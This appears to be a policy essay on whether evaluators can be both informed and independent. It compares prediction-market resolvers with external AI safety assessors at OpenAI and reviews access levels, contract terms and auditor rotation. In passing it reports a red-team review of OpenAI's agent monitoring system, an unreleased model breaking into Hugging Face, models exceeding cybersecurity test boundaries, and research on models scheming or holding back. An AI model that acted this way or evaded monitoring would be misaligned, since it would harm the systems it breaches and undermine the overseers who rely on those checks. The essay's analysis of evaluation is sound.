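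The clause existed before Khamenei died, unlike a clarification issued in the middle of a vote. The traders say that Kalshi didn't disclose it properly. According to *Prediction market Kalshi sued over Khamenei trade carveout* (2026), they say in their complaint that Kalshi later called its earlier disclosures "grammatically ambiguous". Kalshi's co-founder Tarek Mansour defended the ruling by saying that people should not profit from death. CoinGape's *Prediction Market Kalshi Faces Class Action Over Iran War-Linked Bets* reports that the company agreed to reimburse fees and revise its rules on death.

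Kalshi's interest was more likely in its reputation and its relationship with its regulator than in the $54 million. It had no obvious way to gain that money, because losing traders on an exchange normally fund the winners' payouts, but a licensed exchange has good reason not to be seen paying people because someone was killed. An in-house resolver may therefore have a strong interest in how a question is resolved without having a bet on it.

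Polymarket's choice of resolver also served its own interests. Chepkova explains that handing disputes to UMA in 2022 supported Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system, outside the reach of the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket's newer American platform, which that regulator oversees, doesn't use UMA.

Kalshi's rulings are harder for outsiders to investigate than UMA's. Journalists could compare UMA voters' bets with their votes because both are public, but Kalshi deliberates in private. However, Kalshi files its rules with a federal regulator, and because it is an identifiable company, traders who think it cheated them know whom to sue.

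## Can a resolver be both informed and disinterested?

A UMA voter known as "Scout" thinks a resolver can't be both informed and disinterested. Scout, who admitted to voting on bets while holding positions in them, told the Wall Street Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest", as Chepkova reports. By May 2026 a group called UMA.rocks had expelled Scout over allegations of market manipulation.

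This argument confuses a trader's knowledge, which comes from following markets, with the conflict of interest, which comes from holding shares in the disputed market. Someone who has traded political bets for years can still read the rules of one they haven't bet on. UMA could therefore bar people from voting on markets they have bet on and keep much of its expertise, if it could catch those who bet from a second wallet. Scout's point about effort is stronger. UMA pays a voter who guesses the majority's answer as much as one who spends hours on the evidence, so a bet may be a voter's main reason to study the evidence.

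AI evaluators can be paid for their time, so they don't need a bet to motivate them, but they have trouble getting access to evidence. Unlike the evidence in a Polymarket dispute, which is mostly public, most of the evidence about a new AI model belongs to its developer. An evaluator who wants to be well informed needs the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions.

### What an evaluator has to see

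Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access. (These describe what the evaluator can see, whereas the assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an audit supports.)

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
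| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator asks questions and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

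Evaluators with too little access miss dangers. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts, which may be enough for a patient criminal. An evaluator who has time for only 50 attempts will see no success 36% of the time. With 200 attempts, the chance of seeing none falls to about 2%. But if the evaluator has to use the public version, and its safeguards block nine attempts in ten, that chance rises to 67%, even with 200 attempts. A criminal who later got round the safeguards would have the full 2% chance at each attempt. Reading the model's reasoning also helps the evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refused or held back.

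Poor access also causes false alarms. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is 64%. If the evaluator has time to repeat every alarming test and counts only the alarms that recur, that chance falls to about 5%. Internal documents can prevent other false alarms. A model may pass a test on dangerous viruses because its training data contained the answers, and the evaluator may need the developer's records to find out.

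Evaluators often get very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time can make up for a bad start to an investigation. METR was originally going to spend two days at OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because the first data they received had limitations.

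Some tests also need more computing power than outsiders have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it estimated how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review this experiment instead of repeating it, because few organisations outside the major laboratories had the necessary infrastructure. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change its method. But reviewers working from the developer's results are less likely to catch errors in them than a team that repeats the experiment.

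### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Few outsiders have known as much about a developer's safeguards as the two people who worked on METR's review of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the review, which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research worked on from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitoring system's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

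The public learned less than OpenAI did. The two researchers wrote a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's research and security staff, and METR published an account of the work on 22 October, ten weeks after it ended. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR described the exercise as a pilot of deep access, not an attempt at full public transparency.

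The researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR hasn't checked, so the public has only OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the review, which covered only the version in place by 21 July. A short review can't verify later changes, however much the reviewers see. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so it recommends continuous monitoring.

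METR kept its access to OpenAI after criticising the company. Less than four weeks after METR published its findings, OpenAI announced plans for two more METR assessments, including one of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI said that METR would set its own priorities within the agreed scope. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and OpenAI was under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face breach. There is also no public record when a developer quietly stops inviting an evaluator.

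### The ties that come with access

Contracts create some of the strongest ties. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts. It gives three examples of reports published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5.

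The excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to cover the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and even the terms of the contract. If an assessor found a danger so serious that OpenAI abandoned the model, the model would never become public, so the assessor would need OpenAI's written permission to publish the finding. One excerpt lets this restriction lapse after two years, except for trade secrets. A reassuring finding about a released model would be easier to publish, so these terms can make the public record more reassuring than the full evidence.

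The terms had changed by November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to host staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests:

| | OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Transluce's terms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
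| Payment | OpenAI offers fees or free use of its models; some assessors decline | No fee, but free computing power, equipment and workspace |
| The contract's terms | Confidential | Transluce has described them publicly |
| Control of the text | OpenAI must approve it | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Findings about unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise | Transluce can't publish findings about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report |
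| Who decides what the assessor sees | OpenAI | OpenAI, but Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed |

The new terms are clearly better, because readers will at least know where the gaps are. But the ban on publishing findings about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so the ban covers the kind of model that has caused the most alarm.

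Apollo's pilot is longer, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

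The rules on talking to staff could also keep problems from reaching the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under this rule, an employee who knows about a problem that managers would like to hide has good reason to stay silent. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

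In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

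An assessor who can't speak freely to staff is less informed but still depends on OpenAI for everything else. Losing knowledge through restrictions like these therefore doesn't make a resolver more independent, although Scout's argument implies that it would.

### Repeat work, job offers and shares

An evaluator that takes no fee can still want something from a developer. Transluce and OpenAI intend to start a second assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report on OpenAI while it negotiates access for the second assessment. Free computing power from OpenAI is a weaker tie, since Transluce gains little from it once the work ends, but it lets OpenAI influence how many tests Transluce can run.

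Evaluators who return to the same developer may also judge work they took part in. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo and OpenAI have worked together to test OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. One question in the new pilot is whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. Apollo's experience should help it ask the right questions, but it might also make Apollo slower to suspect methods it has already examined.

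Goodfire has the most valuable tie to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might make another such offer, so Goodfire has more to gain from OpenAI's goodwill than from any evaluation fee. OpenAI says that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Calling Goodfire a consultant would remove much of the problem, because people don't expect a consultant to be a neutral judge.

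Individual experts have similar ties. A cooling-off period can weaken them, but its drawbacks depend on which way the person is moving. Making a developer's former employee wait a year before auditing wastes knowledge that quickly goes out of date. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026, that person would have missed four or five models. No knowledge is wasted when an auditor has to wait a year before joining a developer. That wait may make auditing a less attractive career, but it removes the temptation to impress a future employer.

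Share ownership is the easiest conflict of interest to remove. Someone who left Anthropic with 0.001% of its stock would hold about $15 million at the November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a verdict that moved the price by 1% would be worth $150,000 to them. Now that the company is listed, they can sell their shares once any initial ban on selling ends, which would remove that stake without reducing their knowledge of AI.

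### Does changing auditors help?

Financial regulators have tried to stop auditors from growing too close to clients by forcing companies to change audit firms after a set number of years. The new firm has no history with the client, but it also knows less about the accounts. Italy has required such changes for decades. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that Italian companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a forced change than later in the new auditor's term.

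American companies can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client, and found no sign that it became more likely after many years. Companies planning a fraud may look for a new auditor, so the auditor's inexperience with the client isn't necessarily the cause. The Italian result is better evidence on whether inexperience matters, because those companies couldn't choose when to change auditors.

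Rotating auditors therefore seems to lose knowledge, and it is doubtful that it adds independence as long as the client pays each new auditor. Gujarat didn't let a firm audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but auditors still misreported pollution, since every replacement also worked for the factory. Changing the individuals instead of the firm is a less disruptive compromise. American law requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years, while the firm and its records stay. AI evaluators could do the same, or organisations already working inside a developer could swap tasks. If Transluce and Apollo exchanged questions after a year, each question would get a new examiner who already knew OpenAI's systems.

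Embedded evaluations of AI currently last weeks or months, so evaluators are more likely to know too little about a developer than to have worked with it for too long.

### When the evaluator is a government

A government could avoid depending on permission by passing a law that compels access, but government evaluators have often relied on invitations too. Callahan reports for the news site Forkast that the US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for release in June 2026 under a voluntary framework for testing models in advance. Being a public body did not guarantee Britain's institute enough time either, as it got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

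Governments also have interests of their own. A government that buys AI systems wants them to work, so it has reason to test them honestly before signing a contract. But once a ministry has built its operations around a model, an unfavourable verdict becomes expensive and embarrassing. A government that favours its national AI companies may be too strict with foreign ones. If a government is fighting a developer in court, a harsh safety report could help its case.

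A developer's bias just before a release is fairly predictable, so readers can allow for it. A government's bias is harder to correct for because it could go either way, and outsiders may not know which department's interest prevailed. The power to compel access makes this problem more serious, because an official who can demand a company's secrets could also use the demand as a threat.

Some of these roles can be separated. The evaluators could work for a body that neither buys nor promotes AI, under a director whom ministers can't dismiss over a verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* prefers private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed, and recommends that these auditors be free from both political and commercial influence. It also recommends that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, particularly in health and defence. A government would then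 rely on someone else's verdict, but it would keep some influence over the auditors if it also accredited them.

### How much of the trade-off is real?

Giving outside evaluators access to models creates security risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. Some of these tests deliberately use versions with weaker safeguards, so each additional laboratory that runs them adds risk. Testing on the developer's premises reduces this risk, but it makes evaluators depend on the developer's equipment and may expose their tests to the developer.

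Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that learns the questions on a test can train its next model to pass. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs privacy on both sides and considers cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. In principle, a secure computer could run the evaluator's private test on the developer's private model and reveal only the score. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

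Experts are also scarce, and no contract can change that quickly. A few organisations do much of the work, so the same people see several rivals' secrets and might accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. But this hasn't stopped developers from sharing those secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR told readers that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore didn't have to guess whether a company had hidden decisive evidence, though they still had to trust METR.

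Much of the rest comes from contract terms. A developer protects no trade secrets by keeping the terms of an evaluation confidential, by forbidding an assessor to mention that the developer refused a request, or by deciding on repeat work after reading the report. OpenAI dropped the first two restrictions for Transluce, though no law required it to. It could easily change the third by agreeing with Transluce on the dates and access for the 2027 assessment before Transluce finished its first report. OpenAI could then no longer use the second assessment to reward a lenient verdict, and Transluce would know just as much.
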